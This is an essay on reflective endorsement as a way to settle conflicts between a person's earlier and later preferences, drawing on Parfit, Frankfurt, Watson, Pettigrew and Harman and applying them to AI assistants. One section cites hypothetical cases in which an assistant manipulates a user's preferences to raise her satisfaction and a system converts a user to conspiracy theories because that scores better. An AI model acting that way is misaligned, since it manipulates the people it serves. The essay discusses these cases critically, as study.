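# Reflective Endorsement as a Way to Choose Between a Person's Earlier and Later Preferences

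## Which of a changing person's preferences should count?

People's preferences change, so anyone who acts on another person's behalf for long enough will face a conflict between what that person used to want and what they want now. One proposed way to settle such conflicts is reflective endorsement, which means following the preferences that the person, after thinking them over, accepts as the ones to act on. Philosophers raised the problem first, and AI researchers have taken it up because an assistant that serves someone for years faces it too.

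Derek Parfit (1984) gives a much-discussed example in *Reasons and Persons*. A young Russian of the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse that consent if he ever asks for it. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist, and of the man who asks as only his "corrupted later self". In middle age he does ask. Parfit thinks that she might plausibly regard herself as still bound by her promise, and that it might seem to her as if she had obligations to two different people.

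A *time-slice* is a person at one time, or during one period, with the preferences they have then. The young man who signs is one time-slice of the Russian, and the man who wants the document revoked is another. Calling them time-slices does not imply that they are two people. Parfit's own phrase, "successive selves", is a stronger term. He finds it natural when the psychological connections between someone's earlier and later life have become markedly weaker, and he concedes that no fixed criteria settle when a new self has begun. The wife has a problem even if she is sure that she has been married to the same man throughout, because he has told her to do two incompatible things.

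### What counts as a change of preference

The kind of preference change that makes the Russian's case hard is a change in what someone wants for its own sake, rather than in their beliefs about how to get it. Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change* (2023) illustrates the difference with a choice between two lottery tickets. Someone choosing has no reason to favour either ticket until they learn that the left-hand one is the winner, and then they want that one. They wanted a winning ticket all along, and only their information has changed. Similarly, if the Russian had merely discovered that peasants who received land were losing it to moneylenders within a year, he might ask his wife to revoke the document for the peasants' sake, and her decision would be much easier.

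New information can change what a person fundamentally wants, as well as redirect an existing want. Strohmaier and Messerli also describe an outgoing person who learns from a letter that someone they loved has died, and then no longer wants company. This is a fundamental change because the new preference does not follow from the news combined with an older preference.

Some economists have doubted that changes in taste are ever needed to explain behavior. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that a model with fixed tastes can account for apparent changes. In their view, the heroin addict has a constant demand for "euphoria" that becomes harder to satisfy, and the follower of fashion has a constant wish for social distinction that different clothes satisfy in different years. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that heroin acts on the nervous system, where preferences reside, so it would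 be surprising if it didn't change them. They add that the assumptions needed to hold tastes fixed can be as ad hoc as the changes they replace.

The strategy does work for minor preferences. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines enjoying lemon sorbet more on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream more on Fridays, with the pleasure of eating as the constant aim. It is much harder to name a constant aim that socialism served in the Russian's youth and property serves in his middle age, unless that aim is to get whatever he approves of at the time. Pettigrew considers that answer and objects that it gives too little weight to a person's current values, because someone who lived by it would accept any upheaval in their values that left them better satisfied.

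Passing temptation is different again. A smoker makes a friend promise never to hand over cigarettes, even if the smoker begs. Parfit explains that the begging does not release the friend because addiction clouds the smoker's judgement. He puts Odysseus, tied to the mast while the Sirens sang, in the same class. The Russian's judgement need not be clouded. Parfit asks the reader to suppose that the wife does not take her husband's change of mind as a sign that he can no longer judge well.

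People also choose inconsistently for no particular reason. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out the model of this that AI researchers most often use, called Boltzmann rationality:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

The probability that a person picks option c rises with its expected utility, E[U(c)], which measures how well they can expect it to satisfy their preferences. The parameter β measures how reliably they pick the better option. At zero they choose at random, and as β grows without limit they always choose the best. If someone prefers tea to coffee by one unit of utility and β is 2, the model predicts that they will order coffee about 12 per cent of the time, even though their preference hasn't changed. A preference change would be a change in U. This distinction is harder to draw in practice because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress,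 people depart from their best choice in systematic ways as well as random ones, and an observer who sees only the orders may take a while to tell a changed preference from a run of unusual choices.

### Four simple rules

Suppose, then, that the Russian's change is genuine, clear-headed and settled. Perhaps the most natural rule is to serve whatever he prefers at the moment of acting, which means his wife should consent to the revocation he wants in middle age. This rule rests on the ordinary view that a person of sound mind can always waive a promise made to them, whatever the promise said. Parfit compares the case to that of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later contrary order. If the general later tells them to retreat, they should retreat.

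If present preferences always take priority, the preferences that count change as time passes. On the day of the signing, the same rule required everyone to serve the young man, who wanted above all that his later wishes should have no effect. Applied day by day, the rule first helps him bind himself and then releases him, so he can never protect himself against a change that he has good reason to fear. It also disadvantages his later selves. Parfit compares future selves to future generations, who "have no vote", and gives the example of a boy who starts smoking and hardly cares that he may suffer for it fifty years later.

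The wife could instead do what her husband asked earlier. He was of sound mind then, and he foresaw exactly this later request. Some wishes apply only if the person still has them when the time comes. For example, someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want to do so only if they still feel like it by then. The Russian explicitly said that his wish did not depend on his still having it.

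Simon Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, uses Parfit's own principles to argue against this answer. On Parfit's view, only the self who received a promise can release the person who made it, so the wife remains bound. But Parfit also holds that nobody can bind another self by a promise, so Beck argues that the young man was entitled to give up only land that his current self would come to own, not land that a later self would inherit. Beck also supposes that about twenty years have passed, which on Parfit's account weakens psychological connections considerably, so the wife may no longer be the woman who promised. If both have changed only in part, she keeps some of her obligation and he keeps some of his power to release her, and Beck calls it "anybody's guess" whether these cancel out. Half-jokingly, he adds that marriage vows end when a spouse dies, so if the young socialist has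 in effect died, the woman is his widow, and the document requires the consent of a wife.

Beck's objection seriously weakens the earlier-preference rule. If the two men are one person, he can release her from her promise, and if they are two, the first was giving away the second's property. Her loyalty to the man she married survives the objection, and Parfit says that his description is partly a truth about her beliefs and emotions. That loyalty may explain why she refuses, but it doesn't show that refusing serves her husband. The rule also looks weak where no promise is involved. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit wanted more than anything to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting to be one. He did stop, though he thought no less of poetry. He says most people would find it hard to believe that his earlier desire gives him a strong reason to write poems now.

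Serving the *later* preferences gives the same verdict as the first rule once the Russian is middle-aged, but the opposite one on the day of the signing, when it implies that he should not give the land away. The case for this rule is that the older man is the one who will live without the land, and he has seen more of the world. In Pettigrew's modern version of the choice, Fernando can sign an irrevocable agreement for his pension scheme to pay a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He would like to sign, but he knows that once retired he will prefer to give the money to his children.

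Experience is a good reason to defer to later preferences only if it brings wisdom, and the young Russian expects it to corrupt him. Parfit remarks that many poets choose worse poems for each successive edition of their *Selected Poems*. He also points out that someone who can predict a particular change of view, and believes the later view will be better justified, has in effect already changed their mind, so the appeal to future wisdom gives them little further reason to defer. It is strange to ask someone to defer to later values they think worthless. Thomas Nagel, whom Parfit quotes, imagines a man who now values sex, spontaneity, risk and strong emotion, and who believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. A rule that always favoured his later preferences would have him refuse to sign petitions today in case they embarrass him at fifty.

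The remaining rule adds up the preferences of every slice, and its appeal is fairness. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a short essay on the same problem as Pettigrew's book, treats the current self as the temporary holder of an office, who decides for a collective of past, present and future selves with power received from its predecessor and soon to be handed on. The wife should then count the preferences of both the younger and the older husband. But Parfit imagines that for fifty years he has wanted most of all to save Venice and has paid regularly into a fund for it, and that he then loses interest with only a few years left to live. If strength and duration both count, the old wishes outweigh the new ones, and it would be irrational for him to stop paying for something he does not want and will never want again. For the Russian, the answer would depend on his lifespan.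 A man who was a socialist for ten years and a landowner at heart for forty should keep the estate, while one who died soon after his change of mind should have given it up, although neither outlook is any sounder for having lasted longer. Weighting some selves more heavily than others can soften these results, but the weights then have to be justified.

### Endorsement as a tie-breaker

None of the four rules takes any account of what the man himself makes of his change. Reflective endorsement does. A wife who took this route would not ask which husband came first. She would ask which of the two outlooks he accepts once he has considered both. He might admit that comfort had worn his ideals down and that he is sorry for it, in which case refusing him serves him. Or he might tell her that he had never spoken to a peasant when he signed, and that he has since thought for years about what the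 estate is for, and then she has a reason to consent. Since the answer can favour an older preference or a newer one, the test seems to give no date an advantage. (He still has to do the considering at some age, and that will cause trouble.)

The proposal relies on a distinction between first-order and higher-order desires. A first-order desire, such as wanting to smoke, is for something other than one's own desires. A higher-order desire, such as wanting not to want to smoke, is about one's own desires. Pettigrew's character Giang values seriousness in everything and doesn't value frivolity at all, but wishes he valued it a little more. The Russian had both kinds of desire, since he wanted the peasants to have the land and also wanted to remain a man who wanted that.

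Reflective endorsement comes in two main forms. In the first, which owes most to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a helper should serve the first-order desires that the person wants to have and act on. In the second, the helper should serve the preferences that the person would have under improved conditions, such as full information, or would then want their actual self to have.

### Why a helper has the harder problem

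The Russian's problem is not quite the same as his wife's, because at either age he deliberates from his own current values. Parfit argues that in matters of value he must give priority to what he now accepts. Even if he is trying to act on values that hold for all time, the best he can do is act on those he now believes to hold. Pettigrew worries that too much of this priority becomes parochialism, and wants it to be rationally permissible for people to escape their current values. Still, the Russian's current values give him a starting point. His wife is deciding from outside both his younger and older selves. His middle-aged values don't become hers just because he is middle-aged when she must answer, so if she is to side with one of his selves, she needs some other reason.

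An AI assistant is in her position. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find it unclear what it means to align a system with a single person once that person's preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and help her order fast food. This is the Russian's story with smaller stakes, except that the assistant can affect which Alice it ends up serving. Suppose its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learned in training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her to eat well. It soothes her, and she goes on eating badly without guilt. "Final Alice" is truly satisfied and endorses what the assistant did, but "Initial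 Alice" would have been horrified and would have called it manipulation.

Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* when no single course of action is best according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. Their simplest example is Bob, whom a system can expose to conspiracy theories or leave alone. Before he is converted, Bob would never want to see such material, even if he were to become a believer. As a believer, he would always want to see it. If the system scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step, the first exposure scores −100 points and each later one scores +100, so the best policy over three or more steps is to convert him. If the system instead scores every step by Bob's initial preferences, it leaves him alone if he starts out unconverted, but shows him conspiracy theories throughout if he starts out as a believer.

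## How do higher-order desires show what a person really wants?

Bob's preferences change when he becomes a believer, but the example leaves out what he thinks of those preferences. He may be glad that he believes, or he may wish he could stop. Harry Frankfurt built a theory of the will on attitudes like these in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971; reprinted in Gary Watson's *Free Will*, 1982). Frankfurt wanted to explain what it takes to be a person and to have a free will, and he did not discuss whose preferences a helper should serve. His theory matters to helpers because it offers a sense in which one of two conflicting desires can be more truly someone's own, which would be a reason to serve that desire.

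### Desires about desires

Frankfurt starts with second-order desires, the lowest kind of higher-order desires. Some of them have little to do with how the person wants to act. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats drug addicts and wants to know what their craving is like. The physician wants to want the drug but does not want to take it, and he may make sure he can't get any in case the craving comes. Anyone who gave him the drug because he wanted to want it would have misunderstood him.

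Frankfurt uses "will" for the desire that moves someone to act, or would move them if they acted. A *second-order volition* is a second-order desire for a particular desire to be one's will. For example, a man has one if he wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be what moves him. Frankfurt argues that the man must already have some desire to concentrate, because nobody can coherently want to be moved by a desire they lack.

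An agent with no second-order volitions is a *wanton*. Animals, very young children and perhaps some adults are wantons. A wanton can reason well about how to get what he wants, but he doesn't care which of his desires moves him to act. Frankfurt denies that wantons are persons, a claim that the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Frankfurt II* call "a bit stipulative".

Frankfurt illustrates the theory with three drug addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. When he takes the drug anyway, he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own moved him. The wanton addict may have the same two first-order desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to renew the craving if it began to fade. Because he would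 take the drug whatever he thought of the craving, Scanlon reads it as only a coincidence that he acts on a desire he wants to act on. Frankfurt nevertheless holds that he takes the drug of his own free will, because he has made the craving his own.

An observer who recorded only whether each man took the drug would infer the same preference in all three. A helper who knew about their second-order volitions would have a reason to help the unwilling addict stop that does not apply to the willing one. (There are other reasons to help the willing addict stop, such as his health, but they don't come from his own view of his desires.)

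The examples of addicts may make the theory look stronger than it is. A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog suggests that people regard an addict's craving as foreign to her because it is a craving for heroin, not because she rejects it. According to the blog, the usual view among researchers in that field is that people take someone's true self to be whatever draws that person towards what is good. If so, readers who feel that the young socialist is the real Russian may feel this only because they approve of land reform.

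### Attitudes to past and future desires

Frankfurt's addicts have their conflicting desires at the same time. A helper who applies his theory to someone whose desires change has to consider that person's attitudes to desires they used to have or expect to have. Two of his cases involve attitudes to future desires: the physician guards against a craving he doesn't yet feel, and the willing addict is ready to revive his craving if it fades. The young Russian also guards against a future desire by signing the document.

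Suppose that at fifty he asks his wife to consent to the revocation. He may resemble the unwilling addict, wanting the land but also wanting the peasants to have it, and wishing that the second desire would determine what he does. His wife then has a reason to refuse. If he wants the land and is content to be a man who wants it, she has a reason to consent. If he has never considered which desire should move him, the theory doesn't help her decide, and she must fall back on rules based on when he held each preference.

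The case is harder if he has lost all desire to give the land away and regrets losing that desire. By Frankfurt's definitions, this regret can't be a second-order volition in favour of giving, because he no longer has a desire to give that he could want to act on. It is closer to the physician's curiosity. His wife would need to find out whether he wants to become a socialist again and act as one, or only misses how it felt.

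The theory works much better for Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food. Suppose she orders fast food one evening but still cares about her health and wishes that concern would guide what she eats. The assistant then has grounds to refuse without ranking the earlier Alice above the hungry one, because the hungry Alice has both desires and also favours the healthy one. The conflict is between two desires she has at the same time, and she can settle it herself.

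### Watson's objection

Frankfurt's critics asked why a person's second-order volitions should determine what that person really wants. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, pointed out that these volitions are themselves only desires, so bringing them into a conflict just adds more desires to it. A person might be a wanton about them, not caring which of them prevails. Frankfurt himself allowed, in a footnote, that someone may form second-order volitions capriciously and without serious thought, and such a volition falls well short of reflective endorsement.

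Second-order volitions can also persist from influences a person no longer accepts. Watson describes people who feel guilty at the thought of divorce, or of moving away from their family, only because of how they were raised, and who see no justification for the feeling. The middle-aged Russian's wish not to want his estate might be like that. Perhaps he picked it up from student friends whose opinions he no longer respects, and he still feels embarrassed out of habit. If his wife refuses him because of that wish, she may be following his old friends' opinions more than his own.

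She could ask whether he wants to have that wish, but his answer would express a third-order desire, and she could ask the same thing about that. This is the regress of levels, and it needs only three assumptions:

1. Having a desire is not enough to make it what a person really wants.
2. What makes it so is the backing of a desire one order higher.
3. The higher-order desire is also just a desire that the person has, so it needs backing too.

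Nobody can form infinitely many desires, so a person's highest desire has no higher desire backing it. By the first two assumptions, that desire lacks authority, and so does every desire that depends on it. To avoid this conclusion, Frankfurt has to find something other than a further desire to give one of these desires authority.

In 1971, Harry Frankfurt recognized that people could go on forming desires about their desires without end. Only common sense and "a saving fatigue", he wrote, keep them from doing so. His answer was that when someone identifies decisively with a first-order desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders at once. A man who wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate doesn't need to consider whether he wants to want this, because by committing himself he has decided that no such question remains.

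Watson called it arbitrary to stop at a decisive commitment. If the commitment is only a refusal to form desires of a still higher order, a person could have refused one level earlier or later. If it is something more, the desire gets its standing from the commitment rather than from its order. Watson added that people can commit themselves directly to a course of action, so they may not need higher-order desires at all. His point about the source of the desire's standing is harder to answer than the charge of arbitrariness, because a better account of commitment would only confirm it.

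### Decision and satisfaction

In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt conceded that being of a higher order does not give a desire authority. Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, traces how Frankfurt's position then changed. Frankfurt now looked for division among a person's higher-order volitions, as well as between those volitions and the desires that move the person. A wholehearted person has neither division. He becomes wholehearted by making a decision, which makes the desire he decides on fully his own.

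Frankfurt compares this to checking a sum to show that the stopping point is not arbitrary. Someone could check a calculation any number of times, but at some point he accepts the answer without reservation because he believes further accurate checks would only confirm it. That belief gives him a reason to stop, which he would lack if he stopped only because he was tired. Similarly, a person can stop examining his desires once he finds no conflict or doubt among them, and the regress of levels ends there.

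This improves on "resounds", but it relies on a feature of sums that desires may lack. A sum has a right answer whether or not anyone checks it, and that is why accurate checks agree. The young Russian expects to check his ideals again in middle age and get a different result. He can remain committed without reservation only if he thinks the later check will be inaccurate, and he and his older self disagree about whether it will be. Another set of notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describes the commitment as a decision that no more checking is warranted, which need not involve predicting what more checking would find. On that reading, he can expect his ideals to change and still be committed without reservation, but Watson can again ask what justifies the decision to stop checking.

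Rostbøll reports a different problem, raised by the philosopher of action Michael Bratman, which is that people can make decisions unwittingly and fail to identify with them. The Russian might agree to manage the estate for a year, then for another, and realize at forty that he has decided to be a landowner and dislikes having done so. Since he can fail to identify with a decision as well as with a desire, something further is needed to make the decision his own, and the regress starts again.

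Frankfurt gave up the idea that identification is a kind of decision. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992) he added the requirement that the person be satisfied with the higher-order desire that does the endorsing. Being satisfied, in his sense, means "simply having no interest in making changes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describe it as an absence of restlessness or resistance. Frankfurt said it involves no choice or judgement that things should stay as they are, since one could then ask whether the person was satisfied with that choice or judgement. An absence of restlessness is not a further attitude that needs endorsing, so the regress stops.

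Rostbøll objects that satisfaction comes very close to Frankfurt's description of the wanton, who also has no interest in changing what moves him. Frankfurt can reply that the satisfied person has an endorsing higher-order desire and the wanton has none. This distinguishes them at the first level, but Watson's objection was about being a wanton towards one's *higher-order* desires, and at that level it is hard to see how satisfaction differs from not caring. Rostbøll concludes that satisfaction may be necessary for freedom but cannot be sufficient, and that how the person came to be satisfied also matters. Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, argues that the analysis fails because it rests on the attitudes people adopt towards their own desires.

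Other critics doubt that people should want to be wholehearted. Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* argues from cases in which being torn contributes to a person's wellbeing. On Frankfurt's view, there is no truth about where an ambivalent person stands. Someone whose preferences are changing is quite likely to be ambivalent, so the theory may give no answer just when a helper most needs advice. If ambivalence can be good for people, the helper would also be wrong to hurry them into making up their minds.

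### Values in place of higher orders

Watson proposes replacing the division between higher and lower desires with one between what a person values and what they merely desire. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet without thinking there is anything good about doing so. He gives the injury no value at all, rather than a small value that other considerations outweigh. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that they would put forward, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. Together with the person's factual beliefs, these values produce judgements about what to do, all things considered.

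On this account, people usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires should win. The answer may be something they hadn't wanted before. Second-order volitions follow because someone's reasons for giving land away are also reasons for wanting to be moved by the desire to give it away. The Russian can question any particular value, but only from the standpoint of other values he still accepts. If he disowned all of them at once, he would have no standpoint left. The regress of levels therefore doesn't start, since there is no higher position from which he could review his values as a whole.

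Watson's account also helps with temptation. He notes that while a desire lasts, it can make someone think its object is worth pursuing, a judgement they later regret. If Alice praises fast food every evening and regrets it every morning, her assistant has some evidence that the praise doesn't reflect her values. It would have much less evidence if she still defended her choice the next morning.

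Frankfurt replied that people can identify with desires that their judgement does not support. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that if he concluded for some reason that it was not desirable to seek his children's well-being, he would probably go on loving them and would not feel alienated from that love. The reply is persuasive about love, and it means that a helper can reach opposite conclusions by following his theory or Watson's. The Russian at fifty might still believe, in his calmest moments, that the peasants ought to have the land, but love the estate and have no wish to love it less. His wife should then refuse according to Watson's theory, but probably consent according to Frankfurt's.

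Watson's account has an advantage: a wife can discuss her husband's values with him and hear his reasons, whereas a lack of restlessness gives her nothing to assess. But his account doesn't guarantee that the values are really the husband's. In his introduction to the 1982 collection, Watson remarked that the citizens of *Brave New World* might act on exactly the second-order volitions they want, and he admitted that this kind of difficulty applied equally to his own essay.

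### Wholehearted at 25 and at 50

A decision, satisfaction, or the values a person puts forward in Watson's cool moment can each stop the regress of levels at one time without settling anything for the same person at another. A decision happens on a particular day, satisfaction can last for decades but can also end, and the values put forward in a cool moment are the ones the person has then.

Suppose the Russian signs the document at 25 and asks to revoke it at 50. At 25 he wants to give the land away and wants that desire to move him. He has examined the desire without finding any conflict or doubt, feels no restlessness about it, and can defend it calmly as part of a good life. At 50 all of this is true of his desire to keep the land. He is not an unwilling addict, a wanton, or ambivalent at either age. Under Frankfurt's theory, he would have been divided if he had held both outlooks at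 once, and he would have had to resolve the conflict or live with it. He never experienced that conflict because he held them 25 years apart.

He also can't settle the matter by forming desires about his other self. At 25 he rejects the desires he expects to have later, and at 50 he rejects the ones he used to have. At 25 he can also want his later second-order volitions to have no effect, which is roughly what he means by calling his older self corrupted, and at 50 he can dismiss his earlier ones just as thoroughly. A third-order desire at 25 does not outrank a second-order desire at 50, because a desire's order depends only on which desires it is about, and neither self accepts the other's desires as a judgment on his own.

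The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) distinguishes the unity of a mind at one time from the unity between a person's earlier and later selves. Frankfurt's decisions and satisfaction secure the first kind, while some philosophers, including Bratman, look to long-term plans for the second. The hungry Alice could settle her own case because she still had the desire she had asked her assistant to protect. But the more wholehearted the Russian is at 50, the less of his younger outlook remains for his wife to appeal to. If she asks him which outlook he accepts, his answer will be the opposite of the one he would have given on the day he signed, though equally clear.

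## Why must endorsement come from some particular time?

If the Russian's wife waits for his verdict at 75, she still needs a reason to rank it above his earlier ones. By then he will have lived with both outlooks, and since an old man needs little land, he might judge them more fairly than he did at 25 or 50. But he would still be judging from one time-slice, with the preferences he has then. He may have gone back to socialism because he is afraid of dying, or he may want to keep the estate because his grandchildren live on it.

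Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, finds the same difficulty in a decision about adopting a child. He imagines that he values giving his free time to close friends and to an evening club for cognitively disabled adults, and that he prefers having these values to having a parent's. If he adopts, he will come to value raising the child more and to prefer having a parent's values. Asking which values he would rather have "merely pushes the problem back a step", because he then has to choose between his earlier and later second-order preferences.

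### The regress of times

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Two time-slices of one person, A and B, want incompatible things, and neither can settle the matter just by having a preference.
2. According to the proposal, the judgement of an endorsing slice, C, settles it. C considers both preferences and accepts one of them.
3. C exists at a particular time too, and judges with the preferences of that time. C may be A or B, or a slice from some other time.
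4. So C's judgement settles the conflict only if something gives C the authority to decide it.
5. That authority must come from C's own approval, from the approval of another slice, or from something other than endorsement.
6. If it comes from C's own approval, the argument is circular, and A and B can approve of themselves just as well.
7. If it comes from another slice, D, the same question arises about D. A life contains only so many periods of reflection, so the chain of approvals must end with a slice that no other slice approves, or come back to one already in the chain.
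8. If it comes from something other than endorsement, then endorsement does not settle the conflict by itself, and its defenders must either give up the proposal or add to it.

Stopping the regress of levels doesn't help, because the Russian can be wholehearted at 25 and again at 50. It is also hard to simply stipulate a time. Pettigrew considers theories on which people are autonomous only if they would endorse their own preferences on reflection, and asks when they must endorse them. If it must be while they have the preferences, an addict can count as autonomous, which some philosophers want to deny. If it must be at some other time, many new parents don't count as autonomous, because before the child arrived they did not endorse the preferences they have now.

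Step 4 is the most questionable step. C needs authority over A and B if they disagree with C, but may not need any if they agree.

### Who endorses whom

The table below shows three people at two times each. Each row gives one slice's judgement of two preferences, the person's earlier one and their later one.

| Judging slice | Earlier slice's preference | Later slice's preference |
|---|---|---|
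| Addict in January, still using | Rejects (take the drug) | Accepts (stay off it) |
| Addict in December, recovered | Rejects | Accepts |
| Russian at 25 | Accepts (give the land away) | Rejects (keep it) |
| Russian at 50 | Rejects | Accepts |
| Ines at 30 | Rejects (sell the house) | Accepts (keep it) |
| Ines at 60 | Accepts | Rejects |

Ines is an invented example. At 30 she feels like selling her family's house and travelling, but she expects to be wiser at 60 and to want to keep it. At 60 she does want to keep it, but she thinks age has made her timid and she saw things more clearly at 30. If each of the two slices accepts exactly one of the two preferences, the only arrangement missing from the table is both accepting the earlier preference. For a helper, that arrangement works the same way as the addict's case.

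Endorsement settles the addict's case. He craves the drug in January but not in December, yet in both months he gives a helper the same answer about which desire to serve. The helper therefore doesn't need to know whether his January self or his December self has authority over the other. The agreement doesn't prove that either self is right, and his answers would also match if an outsider, such as an AI system, had influenced his reflection both times.

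The Russian's two rows give opposite answers, and the only support for each slice's answer is that slice's own approval, which is the circle in step 6. Ines's case depends on what she means by deferring. If at each age she defers to what she *wants* at the other, her helper should keep the house when she is 30 and sell it when she is 60, which is the Russian's deadlock with the answers swapped. If she defers to what she *judges best* at the other age, the helper gets no answer, because Ines at 30 defers to Ines at 60, who defers back to Ines at 30.

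*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* gives an example of each deadlock in a choice between two lives. In one, you will prefer whichever life you choose, and in the other, whichever life you don't. To tell which life is better for you, you seem to need a vantage point that stays the same whichever one you live, and your preferences don't provide one.

Taking a vote among more slices would not reliably break the deadlock, because the result depends on which slices are counted. An example Pettigrew uses to discuss temptation shows this. At 1 p.m. he would most like to spend five minutes on social media, and would rather not log on at all than stay for thirty. Once he has logged on, he wants the thirty minutes. At 1.31, after he has logged off, he again thinks five would have been best. If those three moments each get a vote, five minutes wins by two to one. If every minute from 1.00 to 1.31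 gets a vote, thirty minutes wins by about thirty to two. If every minute of the day gets a vote, five minutes wins again.

Longer-lived selves raise the same problem. Pettigrew notes that a self might last from one change of preferences to the next, perhaps for years. Counted that way, the Russian has two selves and the vote is a tie. But if he went through three different kinds of socialism in his youth, all of which favoured giving away the land, the socialists win by three to one. Weighting each outlook by how long it lasts would make the result depend on his lifespan again, which was a problem for adding up preferences. In any case, majority rule is not itself an endorsement. It might have some claim on his slices if they all accepted it, but the Russian at 25 has no reason to, since he expects to be in the minority for most of his life.

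### Being glad afterwards

People often favour the later self because it knows how things turned out. Elizabeth Harman examines this idea in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009). Deciding one evening whether to work on a paper or go to a film, she realizes that if she works she will be glad the next day that she did, and concludes that she should work. This seems to be good reasoning. A fourteen-year-old girl could reason the same way about having a child, since if she has one she will love it and be glad she had it. Harman thinks the girl should nevertheless wait until she is ready to be a good mother and has had a better chance of an education.

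Later gladness is easy to dismiss when, for example, a drug has warped someone's perceptions so badly that they are happy with choices that harm them. The young mother, by contrast, can see that waiting would have been better for her, and better overall, but she still doesn't wish that her child had never existed. Harman considers this attitude entirely reasonable.

Harman argues that the reasoning fails because it depends on a false principle, Reflection for Desires. According to this principle, you should prefer something now if you can reasonably expect to prefer it later, with good reason, and do not expect to be worse informed or a worse judge of value by then. The principle gets some of its appeal from a similar one about beliefs. If you know that tomorrow, with better evidence, you will believe that it rained in the night, you may as well believe it now. But beliefs always aim at the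 truth, she points out, and the truth about last night will be the same tomorrow. Preferences can reasonably depend on whom a person loves, which changes over time. The girl has no child yet, so she does not have the mother's reason for being glad.

If she waits and has a son, Tommy, in her twenties, she will also be glad of her choice, because Tommy would not exist if she had conceived at fourteen. So the same reasoning supports both conceiving now and waiting. One response is that she can't go wrong, since she will be content either way, but Harman replies that her life will go so much better if she waits that conceiving now would be unreasonable. Choosing whichever option would leave her *more* glad doesn't solve the problem. Harman imagines Mary, who can barely support her four children and whose family would be considerably worse off with a fifth. Yet Mary would be more intensely glad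 to have had the fifth child than to have stopped at four, because people feel more strongly about a child they love than about having been prudent.

The mother at thirty looks like an excellent endorsing slice because she is well informed, clear-headed and unmanipulated. If her approval can still fail to show that she chose well, then being later and better informed does not give a slice authority over earlier ones. The argument is most convincing where there is a child to love, and the Russian's case concerns an estate. But Harman thinks the point is more general. She imagines joining the army reserves in peacetime, knowing it will make her tougher and more respectful of authority and that she will come to value both changes. She doesn't now mind being what others would call lazy, and she likes her habit of challenging authority. Harman argues that her future approval doesn't show that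 she should join, though she admits the mistake is harder to see here. In her view, when later gladness comes from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been, it doesn't show that the choice was right. The Russian at 50 may well be unable to identify with a man who gave everything away.

Helpers tend to use the second-person version, "you'll be glad I did it". Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, takes a story from the journalist A. J. Liebling about an old French circus clown. The clown said on television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. If the father had correctly predicted his son's gratitude, he would still have had no right to do it. Howard also discusses a case from John Rawls, in which a psychiatrist gives a patient shock therapy that changes her philosophical beliefs, and she later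 approves of both the new beliefs and the treatment. If the only explanation of her approval is that she had the treatment, it can't justify the treatment. But Howard thinks that Rawls dismisses later approval too quickly. Everyone's values have causes, and a child who is made to take piano lessons may grow up with good reasons of her own for being glad of them. (Howard writes of endorsement instead of consent because philosophers dispute whether anyone can consent to what has already happened. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, argues that they can.)

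Howard proposes looking at every option. A predicted attitude supports an action if the person would reasonably be glad of it and would also reasonably regret the alternative. In the table's terms, the possible later selves have to agree. Harman holds that parents should choose a cochlear implant, a device that gives deaf people a form of hearing, for a deaf baby. Howard rejects her assumption that it is worse to be deaf, and expects that the child would reasonably be glad of either decision. The possible later selves therefore disagree, and the parents have to decide on other grounds. Howard's test also gives no answer for Milo, a boy in a children's book who longs to be out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out.

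The clown's son would also be glad either way, yet Howard thinks the father can tell what to do. If he breaks the boy's legs, the boy's gladness may be an adaptive preference, meaning one that a person forms without noticing it because their options have shrunk. If he doesn't, there is no such reason to distrust the boy's gladness. This is a sensible way to break the tie, but it depends on how each endorsement came about, so it is an instance of step 8, where something other than endorsement decides between the two.

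### Is endorsement only evidence?

Harman still thinks later gladness can be evidence that a choice is right. In the case of the paper, the work will go better if she stays in, and this explains both why she should stay in and why she will be glad that she did. Her gladness doesn't make the choice right, but she can rely on it as a sign that it is, unless she has some particular reason not to. Endorsement in general might work like this. If a slice's endorsement is only evidence of what is good for the person, we no longer need to ask which slice has authority, only how reliable each slice's endorsement is.

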